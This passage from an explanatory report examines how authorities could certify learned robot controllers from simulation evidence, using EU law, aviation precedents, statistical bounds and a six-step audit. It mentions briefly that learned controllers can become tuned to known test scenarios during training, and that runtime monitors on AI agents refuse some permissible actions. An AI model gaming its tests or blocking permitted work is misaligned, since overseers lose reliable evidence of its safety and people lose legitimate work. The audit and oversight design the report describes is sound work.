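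### Start dates and the gap until 2028

Industry groups asked for a delay to the cybersecurity and AI provisions in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025), and CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) repeated the request for the cybersecurity provisions. An amendment in July 2026 left the start date unchanged, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In late November, Corriere del Ticino's *Macchinari svizzeri, dal 2027 arrivano nuovi ostacoli per l'export verso l'Ue* (2026) still reported that the new rules would affect Swiss exporters from 2027.

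Under the July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. One of the AI Act provisions that the new requirements must reflect calls for testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Machinery law could therefore soon require manufacturers to specify a failure probability before testing, though the AI Act doesn't set a value.

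Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticizes the gap until then. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why. The Machinery Regulation already requires a record if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But the record is only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority asks, so the clause requiring it gives an injured worker no right to it.

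### Robots that can fall over

For industrial robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers robot arms in one part and complete installations in another, including those where people work beside the robot. A warehouse vehicle without an arm falls under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Both standards assign reliability levels to safety functions. At performance level d, a common requirement, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

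Engineers usually calculate this rate from component failure data and the system's ability to detect its own faults. This method works for a scanner with two independent circuits, but the main concern with a neural network is that it may make the wrong decision while all its hardware works. Supporting the same rate by sampling takes 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. A thousand simulators running in real time would need 125 days, and engineers would still have to bound the simulator gap.

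Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but it can make a balancing robot, such as a humanoid, collapse. Neither standard was written for this problem. The Machinery Regulation requires that machines be stable enough not to fall and that emergency stops not create additional risks. In 2025 an ISO working group was developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

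The warehouse formula fails for such a robot too. The repaired version, "*d* > 0.5 or *v* < 0.01", permits a humanoid to stand still 0.4 m from a worker. But if the robot is 1.7 m tall and topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, and it can strike anyone within 1.7 m. A better rule would limit the chance of a fall near people and require the robot to reach a stable crouch before its power goes off. Under that rule the balance controller performs a safety function, and in many humanoids it is a learned network. Testing it in simulation also depends heavily on foot contact, which is one of the hardest things to simulate accurately.

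### Simulation in aviation

Aviation has used simulators for decades, with stricter numerical criteria than road or machinery law. Under European specifications for flight training devices, an operator must show that a full flight simulator matches recorded flights of the real aircraft. In a normal climb, for example, airspeed must agree within 3 knots and the rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet per minute. The operator repeats these comparisons regularly. A simulator that meets the tolerances is good enough to train pilots in the tested manoeuvres, but the comparisons do not measure how often an aircraft will crash.

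Collision-warning systems are closer to the warehouse case, because their standards include a target for simulated failures. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) specifies a standard model of aircraft encounters. When only one of the two aircraft has the system, the expected number of collisions must be at most 18% of the number when neither has it. All developers must therefore meet the same target on the same distribution of scenarios.

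A ratio is also less sensitive to some simulator errors than an absolute rate. Suppose the warehouse's old controller breaks the rule in 40 simulated missions and the new one in 8, always when someone steps out. If people step out twice as often in reality as in the simulator, both numbers roughly double and the ratio stays at about 0.2. The ratio would change if the new controller also failed in glare that the simulator left out.

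Simulation has a narrower use in drone rules. Under the European risk-assessment method for drone operations, an operator seeking a medium level of assurance can use flight tests, or simulation proven valid for the purpose, to show that emergency procedures are adequate. Such simulation could support a procedure for lost radio contact, but not a general claim that the drone's learned controller is safe.

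### Learned software in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for machine learning. It published a proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

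Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (level 1) or works with them (level 2). A network that recommends a turn to a pilot could fall within that scope, but a drone that turns by itself, with nobody able to intervene, would belong to a higher level of autonomy.

The work builds on EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that sets out a process called learning assurance. Developers define the operating domain, show that their data represent it, and verify both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. They should also give quantitative bounds on how well the network performs on new data. Computing a Clopper–Pearson bound from fresh, independent samples would be one way to get these, but like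 the first ACAS Xu proofs, it would cover only the network's outputs, not the aircraft's motion.

Developers of aviation software can already replace some tests with mathematical proof under DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main software standard, DO-178C. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Developers must also justify every assumption and still run some tests on the target computer.

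Statistical model checking cannot meet that definition, because a 95% bound can be wrong one time in 20. A Reluplex proof could in principle meet it, if the proof also accounts for arithmetic rounding errors. Ordinary software testing would add little for a neural network. DO-178C requires developers to measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise, but a few inputs can run every line of a network's code without revealing much about its decisions.

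### Why regulators accepted these simulators

The accepted simulators had several advantages that the warehouse robot's simulator mostly lacks.

| Case | What the simulator had to support | How stable the process is | Shared data | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin controllers | Starting a trial on people | Fairly stable physiology, with daily rhythms missing at first | One model and set of virtual patients | Supervised clinical trials |
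| Flight training | Practising tested manoeuvres | Stable aerodynamics | Recorded flights of the same aircraft type | Regular comparisons and supervised flying |
| Collision warnings | Fewer collisions than without the system | Stable aircraft motion, less predictable pilots | A standard encounter model | Monitoring in service |
| Warehouse robot | A failure probability in normal use | Stable braking on a known floor, but changeable workers | None in common use | Whatever the authority or operator requires |

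The supervised trials that followed simulation probably mattered most for insulin, because they made the simulator's errors survivable. The early simulator did not model daily rhythms, so a regulator who relied on it alone could have approved a controller that overdosed people at dinner. A warehouse authority could similarly use simulation to justify a restricted trial long before it accepts simulation as evidence for a bound of one in a million.

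The practice of sharing data would be harder to copy. If 200 warehouses each contributed 5,000 logged missions, an event that occurs once in 100,000 missions would appear about ten times in the combined log. Virtual workers based on that log would give every manufacturer the same test, and an authority could keep some of these workers secret so that no manufacturer could train a controller on them. But aisle widths and working habits differ between sites, and a combined average may not describe any single site well.

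People also change their behaviour in response to the machine, even with medical devices. The body responds to insulin in much the same way whichever controller calculates the dose, but a patient who trusts the controller may stop entering meals. A simulator that assumes accurate meal entries will then overstate the system's performance.

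## How an authority could check a simulation-based certificate

The warehouse manufacturer can submit a formula, 2,995 simulated missions without a violation, and a bound of 0.001 on the failure probability. But the manufacturer built the simulator, chose the scenarios and ran the tests. An authority could check this evidence in six steps. The order matters because re-running a test proves little if the manufacturer could still change the formula or the controller after seeing the results.

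The robot is covered by machinery law, which has no rules for simulators. The last column of the table therefore shows the status each step would have under EU Regulation 2022/1426 if the robot were a driverless vehicle.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses | Access needed | Under the EU road-vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the formula and scenario distribution | Rules or scenarios changed to suit the results | A formula that was wrong from the start | The formula, scenario generator and test plan | The authority must check the test plan; depositing it before testing is a proposal |
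| 2. Freeze the controller and simulator | Results from a different version | Faults in the frozen versions | Both files, or fingerprints of them, and a robot from production | The manufacturer must store simulator versions and identify the vehicle's software; a freeze before testing is a proposal |
| 3. Re-run missions from stored seeds | Invented, altered or wrongly scored results | A lucky batch picked from many | A working simulator and a sealed copy of the controller | Permitted but not required |
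| 4. Test on unseen scenarios | Tuning to known tests | Situations the simulator cannot represent | A way to load new scenarios | The authority may request extra scenarios; keeping them secret is a proposal |
| 5. Run paired physical missions | Large simulator errors that occur often | Rare simulator errors | The robot, a test site and independent sensors | Some physical tests are compulsory; pairing them with simulated runs is permitted but not required |
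| 6. Recompute the bound | Wrong statistics and uncounted attempts | False assumptions about scenario frequencies | Raw counts from every attempt | Permitted but not required; a register of all attempts is a proposal |

### Fixing the test before it starts

The manufacturer can deposit its formula, scenario distribution and planned number of runs with the authority, or deposit only a cryptographic hash of the files containing them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 64 characters that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The manufacturer can therefore keep the files private until it submits them, and the authority can then use the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

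*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used hashes this way in an audit of AI agents that control smart homes, locking every rule, threshold and prediction before the researchers looked at the test data. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, has a simpler safeguard for crash simulations. Its *Supporting Protocol Crash Protection Virtual Testing* requires manufacturers to submit their simulated results at least two weeks before the physical sled tests, so they cannot adjust a model to fit the measurements.

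The controller and simulator need fingerprints too, so that an inspector can take a robot from the production line and check that it carries the network the manufacturer tested. Ciuffo and colleagues also consider it crucial that the authority approves the simulation methods before the manufacturer uses them for verification.

Even after a freeze, the manufacturer can still choose a lucky batch. If it restarted with a new seed after each failure, it could expect to find 2,995 clean missions in a row within a few hours on a thousand simulators, even if the robot failed twice as often as claimed. An inspector who replays that seed will see the same clean missions and no sign of the discarded runs.

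The authority can prevent this by choosing the seed itself after the manufacturer has deposited the hashes. The manufacturer then gets one attempt at a batch it could not have tried beforehand.

### Replays and new scenarios

Replaying stored missions shows whether the manufacturer reported its results correctly, but replaying only a sample is a weak check. If the manufacturer hid three failures among the 2,995 missions, replaying 59 missions at random would find at least one of them only about 6% of the time. Replaying every mission would find all three, and would take three minutes on a thousand simulators or 50 hours on one computer running in real time. If the manufacturer does not want its network to leave the building, the inspector can run the sealed files at the manufacturer's premises, where the Regulation already allows authorities to inspect confidential material.

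The authority can then draw a fresh batch from the same scenario distribution with its own random seed. Suppose the manufacturer reported no failures in 2,995 missions and the authority finds 12 in another 2,995. If the true failure rate were the same in both batches, the chance that all 12 failures would fall in the authority's batch would be about 1 in 4,000. The manufacturer probably tuned the controller to its own scenarios or left out failures.

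Tests on scenarios outside the agreed distribution can find faults but do not contribute to the bound. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), an assessor's confirmatory tests can lie inside the operating domain, at its boundary or beyond it. An inspector could simulate the warehouse robot with a heavy load on a wet floor, a condition the manufacturer has excluded, to see whether it refuses to drive.

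Whether the manufacturer sees the scenarios in advance depends on the procedure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards organization, has proposed that an assessor who notices a missing scenario should tell the manufacturer and request more evidence under agreed protocols. This helps fill gaps in coverage, but it also lets the manufacturer train the controller on the new scenario before testing it. Freezing the controller before the assessor discloses the scenario would prevent this. A related SAE proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026), describes confirmatory tests as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing, which is a narrower purpose than looking for failures the manufacturer missed.

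### The power of physical spot checks

Physical missions cost much more than simulated ones, so an authority will run few of them. The table shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one breach.

| True failure probability | 59 missions | 299 missions | 2,995 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% | 26% |

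An hour of physical testing will usually expose a robot that fails in one mission in 20, but almost never one that fails in one mission in a thousand, so an hour without failures is poor support for the manufacturer's claim. Likewise, 59 paired missions will probably reveal a simulator gap that exceeds the tolerance in 5% of missions, but probably not one that exceeds it in 0.1%.

An authority learns more from spot checks when it aims them at difficult missions. In the earlier shelving example, people step out in 1% of missions and the robot fails in 5% of those. A random sample of 59 missions has about a 3% chance of including a breach, but a sample of 59 missions in which a dummy steps out has a 95% chance. The result bounds only the failure rate in missions with a step-out, so the authority has to weight it by how often step-outs occur.

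Under Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a manufacturer of a car with driver assistance compares its model with physical tests and predicts the car's ratings from simulation. Euro NCAP then verifies the ratings with physical spot tests. The 2024 draft of this protocol calls for choosing the spot-test scenarios at random, which gives manufacturers a reason to make all their predictions accurate, since they do not know which ones Euro NCAP will check.

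Someone also has to measure the physical result independently of the machine under test. Zhan and colleagues compared simulated smart-home tasks with the same tasks on real devices. The simulator passed all 240 trials with lights, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second, which a later check of the lights would have missed. For example, an agent could switch off a lamp and get a report a tenth of a second later that it was off, while the camera still showed it on. Similarly, a log that records a robot's position only once a second could miss the robot briefly coming too close to a worker.

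Zhan and colleagues also tried a second simulator. Its results agreed with the first simulator's in every case both covered, so it did not reveal any errors the two shared. An authority with its own simulator could detect tampering, but that simulator might have the same errors as the manufacturer's.

Zhan and colleagues required a check in advance that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, and changing daylight invalidated some sessions. They left trials without usable evidence out of the failure rates but reported how many there were. An authority calculating a safety bound should count such trials against the manufacturer. If three of the 59 paired missions have no usable recording, or the simulator cannot reproduce them, the upper bound rises from 5% to nearly 13%.

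When a robot fails an assessor's test, the manufacturer may argue that the test was at fault. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarizes a proposed procedure for the UN rules, in which the manufacturer repeats the test and develops a remedy if it gets the same result. If the result differs, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on next steps. This works for faults that recur every time, but a robot that fails a scenario one time in five will pass a single repeat 80% of the time. The authority should therefore count the original failure when it recomputes the bound, even if the repeat passes.

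That calculation assumes the missions are independent, which the authority may doubt. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how assessors can include this doubt in the calculation and see how much it lowers their confidence.

### Adding up the warehouse dossier

Suppose the audit finds no tampering. The simulated missions, rescored with the tolerance for simulator error, support a bound of 0.001. A comparison with the warehouse log shows that some scenarios could be up to five times as common in reality as in the simulator, which raises this bound to 0.005. In 59 paired missions, no gap exceeded the tolerance, so larger gaps occur in at most 5% of missions. The bound on the physical robot's failure probability is

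5 × 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.055.

As in the earlier calculation for paired runs, the two statistical bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence. The factor of five has no confidence level, so the authority has to accept it based on the log.

The sum is valid only if the paired missions match real operation, for example because the authority chose them at random from the log. If they came from the simulator's scenario distribution, the factor of five would also apply to the gap term, and the total would be 0.255.

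At 60 missions an hour, a failure probability of 0.055 means an average of 3.3 breaches an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the dossier does not show that. The next table compares ways to improve the bound, assuming that no additional mission has a breach and every additional gap stays within the tolerance.

| Evidence | Time needed | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| The original dossier | – | 0.055 |
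| About 30,000 simulated missions instead of 2,995 | 30 minutes on a thousand simulators | 0.0505 |
| A log showing that the simulated frequencies are correct | Several weeks | 0.051 |
| 299 paired missions instead of 59 | 5 hours of robot time | 0.015 |
| 2,995 paired missions | 50 hours of robot time | 0.006 |
| 2,995 paired and about 15,000 simulated missions | 50 hours of robot time and 15 minutes on the simulators | 0.002 |

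Adding paired missions lowers the bound most, because the gap term makes up over 90% of it. Extra simulated missions help only once the gap term is small. But 2,995 physical missions without a breach would support a bound of 0.001 without any simulation.

The authority could gather these missions in a restricted trial with a supervisor ready to press the stop button. A trial without a breach would give direct evidence for the 0.001 figure under those conditions, although workers may behave differently when a supervisor is watching.

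### Twelve releases a year

Each software update produces a new controller that needs its own bound. A manufacturer that issues a release every month has to divide the 5% error allowance among the year's twelve tests, as it would for repeated rounds of training. Each release then needs 5,478 clean missions instead of 2,995.

A thousand simulators can run these in six minutes. Covering three years of monthly releases in the same way would take 6,576 clean missions per release. Simulated evidence is therefore quick to renew, and an authority could automate the procedure. The manufacturer would upload each release's hash, receive a seed and return the results.

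Physical evidence takes longer to collect. The manufacturer needs 107 paired missions per release to keep a 5% bound on the simulator gap at 95% confidence over all twelve releases, which adds up to about 21 hours of robot time a year. It can skip these missions only for updates that leave the gap unchanged.

The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends testing updates in increasingly realistic stages. For the robot, the new network would first run on an ordinary computer, then on the robot's own computer connected to the simulator, and finally on the complete robot. The second stage can reveal that the network gives correct answers too slowly, which simulation tests on a faster computer would miss.

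An authority may also want to give the manufacturer credit for good earlier releases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how to do this with conservative Bayesian inference. The authority states only what it is willing to believe beforehand, and the method uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that belief.

Suppose the authority is 80% confident that a new release fails in at most one mission in 10,000. In the worst case, there is a 20% chance that the failure probability is just above one in 1,000. After 1,731 missions without a failure, the authority can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. If it starts with 50% confidence, it needs 3,270 such missions, more than the 2,995 of the ordinary test. Unlike the confidence level in that test, this 95% is the probability that the release meets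 the one-in-1,000 limit, but it depends on the authority's initial belief. An earlier network's good record is weak support for 80% confidence if the manufacturer has since retrained the whole network.

The Netherlands suggested a different approach to updates at the UN in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposed auditing how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. Such an audit could reduce paperwork and might reveal that a company routinely skips tests. But a sound process can still produce a bad network, and skipping six minutes of simulation saves too little time to be worthwhile.

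### Monitoring with the same formulas

Once the robot is in service, its operator can score every recorded mission with the STL formulas used for approval. This gives a failure rate for real workers and floors, with situations arising as often as they do in practice. But the distances now come from sensors rather than the simulator. If the monitor uses the same camera that guides the robot, and that camera fails to detect a worker, the log will show no breach. Ceiling cameras over a few busy aisles would provide an independent check.

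A monitor can also intervene, for example by stopping the robot when the distance margin gets too small, but it may stop the robot unnecessarily. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will interrupt about 6% of one-minute missions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) therefore measures how often its monitors refuse permissible actions and how much overhead each check adds, and argues for taking these measurements in simulation before deployment. A monitor that can stop the robot also affects its behaviour, so the manufacturer has to include it in the frozen version.

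Monitoring is more useful if the authority decides in advance what result would lead it to suspend approval. A robot that works day shifts completes about 10,000 missions a month, so at the permitted failure probability of 0.001 it should have about ten breaches a month. If the authority suspends approval at 20 or more breaches in a month, a robot exactly at the limit has about a 4% chance of suspension over a year of monthly checks. A robot with twice the permitted failure probability would be suspended in the first month about half the time, and within three months about 90% of the time. A robot with three times the permitted probability would be suspended in the first month 98% of the time.

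Counting breaches is much too slow for a limit of one in a million, so the operator can compare how often near misses occur in simulation and in real missions. Suppose 1% of simulated missions are near misses, with scores below 0.15. If the simulator is accurate, 10,000 real missions should include about 100 near misses, and the probability of 140 or more is only about 1 in 10,000. A count of 140 would therefore show that the simulator underestimates how often near misses occur.

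The certificate should lapse, or at least stop applying until someone reviews it, if any of these things happens:

- The fingerprint of the software on the robot no longer matches an approved release.
- The number of breaches reaches the limit set in advance.
- Workers step out more often than the factor of five allows.
- The operator changes the layout, floor or loads beyond the stated operating domain.
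- The manufacturer discovers an error in the simulator that could have hidden failures.

It should also expire after a fixed period, such as a year, because slow changes like brake wear may not trigger any of these conditions.

European law already uses statistical checks on emissions from vehicles in service. Under EU rules reproduced by the legislation tracker Lexaris, an authority tests sampled vehicles one after another and uses a sequential statistical method to decide whether the sample passes. If it fails, the CO₂ values of all vehicles concerned should be corrected, because passing is a condition for keeping the emissions approval. An authority could apply the same method to robots' breaches of a safety formula, but it would have to act faster than it does on emissions figures, because a robot that hits people has to stop immediately.

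### What the manufacturer gains by hiding

The manufacturer knows which scenarios its robot handles badly, and it loses money if the authority finds out. Michiel van Ratingen of Euro NCAP described a similar incentive in CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*. If a company pays its engineers to deliver five stars, he said, "you optimise your vehicle to become five stars". From 2029, Euro NCAP plans to have test drivers assess more kinds of driver assistance over long distances and in many situations.

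Learned controllers make this kind of tuning easier because it can happen during ordinary training, without anyone intending to cheat. Secret test scenarios counter this only while they stay secret. After a failed test, the manufacturer will want to know what went wrong, and once the authority explains, it needs a new scenario for the next attempt.

Withheld failures are harder to detect. Suppose the manufacturer runs 89 paired missions, two of which exceed the tolerance, and submits only the 59 from a later session with no failures. It reports a gap bound of 5%, but the full record supports only 6.9%. Reporting all 89 missions would have raised the total only from 0.055 to 0.074. The authority can give manufacturers a reason to report failures by accepting reported ones with the weaker bound they produce and refusing approval if it discovers unreported ones. Inspectors could look for unreported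 failures using the robot's operating log, which shows how many missions it has driven.

Independent laboratories help, although the manufacturer usually chooses and pays them. A Commission proposal for the UN guidance would not require either the manufacturer or an outside testing organization to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratory competence and impartiality (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

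Sometimes the applicant itself lacks access. A British paper from October, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicles that use them. It notes that this would allow independent audits and avoid repeated assessments, but that companies might withhold information from each other and legal responsibility might become unclear. For example, a supplier that sold the warehouse manufacturer its navigation network might refuse to disclose the training scenarios. The authority should then be able to get them directly from the supplier.

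### Pass marks, expert judgement and service data

Some of these problems would be simpler if the law set a numerical pass mark, such as a failure probability of at most 0.001 at 95% confidence. Every manufacturer would face the same limit, and anyone with the data could check the result. An inspector would also find it easier to refuse a powerful company for missing a number than for making an unconvincing argument. But if the limit applied only to the simulated failure probability, the warehouse robot would pass, even though the lowest bound its dossier supports for the physical robot is 0.055. The pass mark therefore has to apply to the physical robot, and the law has to specify how to add the terms in the bound.

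Even then, the failure probability depends on the formula. The surging robot described earlier could pass with a failure probability of zero, but an expert who watched a few recordings would notice the problem at once.

In a safety case, which is the approach the UN rules take, experts judge the manufacturer's whole argument. The main reason to use one is that experts can question a formula, notice a missing scenario or decide that a simulator is good enough for braking but not for contact. But a well-written document can also persuade them, and a small authority may have nobody who can tell a valid bound from an invalid one. The six-step audit would give authorities results that do not depend on how well the manufacturer writes.

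Others would rely mainly on data from service, which avoid the two largest problems in the dossier, the simulator gap and the assumed frequencies. These data also accumulate quickly. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day complete 96,000 missions a day, so in about a month they could complete the 3 million needed to test a limit of one in a million. However, if the true failure probability were 0.055, the fleet would commit over 5,000 breaches on its first day.

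The three approaches work better in sequence than as alternatives. Expert review can catch a bad formula, and simulation can screen out a bad controller before it operates around people. A numerical limit can then determine how many robots may operate, and that number can rise as service data lower the bound. The FIA, an international motoring federation, takes a similar view of the UN rules. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, advocacy director Stefano Ammirati calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

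### Whether approval turns the road into a laboratory

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, objects to relying on evidence from use. He argues that authorities cannot fully inspect automated driving systems or verify their real-world behaviour in a laboratory. The EU Regulation therefore limits where vehicles may drive, replaces the examination of individual components with scenario tests of overall behaviour, and moves much of the testing and surveillance onto the road. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of an endless experiment. He concludes that type approval leaves the risks unresolved, and that both the rules and the technology have to be adjusted after vehicles are on sale.

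Jenna Burrell attributes the opacity of algorithms to corporate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and the complexity of machine learning. Eriksson adds a fourth source, behaviour that emerges only when a system interacts with an open physical environment. An audit can partly address secrecy by giving inspectors a sealed controller to run, but it can't do much about emergent behaviour, because nobody knows how workers will adapt to a robot until they work beside it.

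The arithmetic supports much of his description. The dossier's bound of 0.055 will fall substantially only when the robot completes more physical missions. Road deaths are so rare that gathering enough evidence about them would take far more driving than any test programme could provide, so some of the evidence will have to come from actual use.

No amount of testing before release can rule out rare failures, so an authority that insisted on certainty would never approve anything. Meanwhile, people would keep driving and causing fatal crashes at known rates. Medicine has the same problem, and evidence about a drug is still collected from patients after it goes on sale. Regulators can control how quickly they react to bad results and how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak.

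The EU rules already do some of this by requiring physical tests and prompt incident reports, and by capping registrations of each vehicle type at 1,500 a year. The European Commission also chose to lift the cap first for self-parking cars, which may drive no faster than 30 km/h.

But the comparison with medicine also strengthens Eriksson's criticism. Unlike the volunteers who tested automated insulin delivery, pedestrians have not agreed to take part, and they may not know that an approaching car is part of a fleet under observation. Doctors could also step in during the insulin tests. The Regulation sets no number of failures at which approval must end. Its reporting clauses, as published on EUR-Lex, require that the results be reported to authorities and the Commission but do not require publication.

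Antonio Avenoso, who heads the European Transport Safety Council, argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (2026) that Europe's systems for transparency and investigation have not kept pace with vehicle software. He is writing about cars that steer and overtake under a driver's supervision.

The reply to Eriksson would be much stronger if approvals included a cap on fleet size that rises only with evidence, a stopping rule fixed in advance, and public results. A warehouse could adopt all three more easily than a city, because the employer can tell every worker about the trial, show them the breach count each week, and give them a say in whether it continues.
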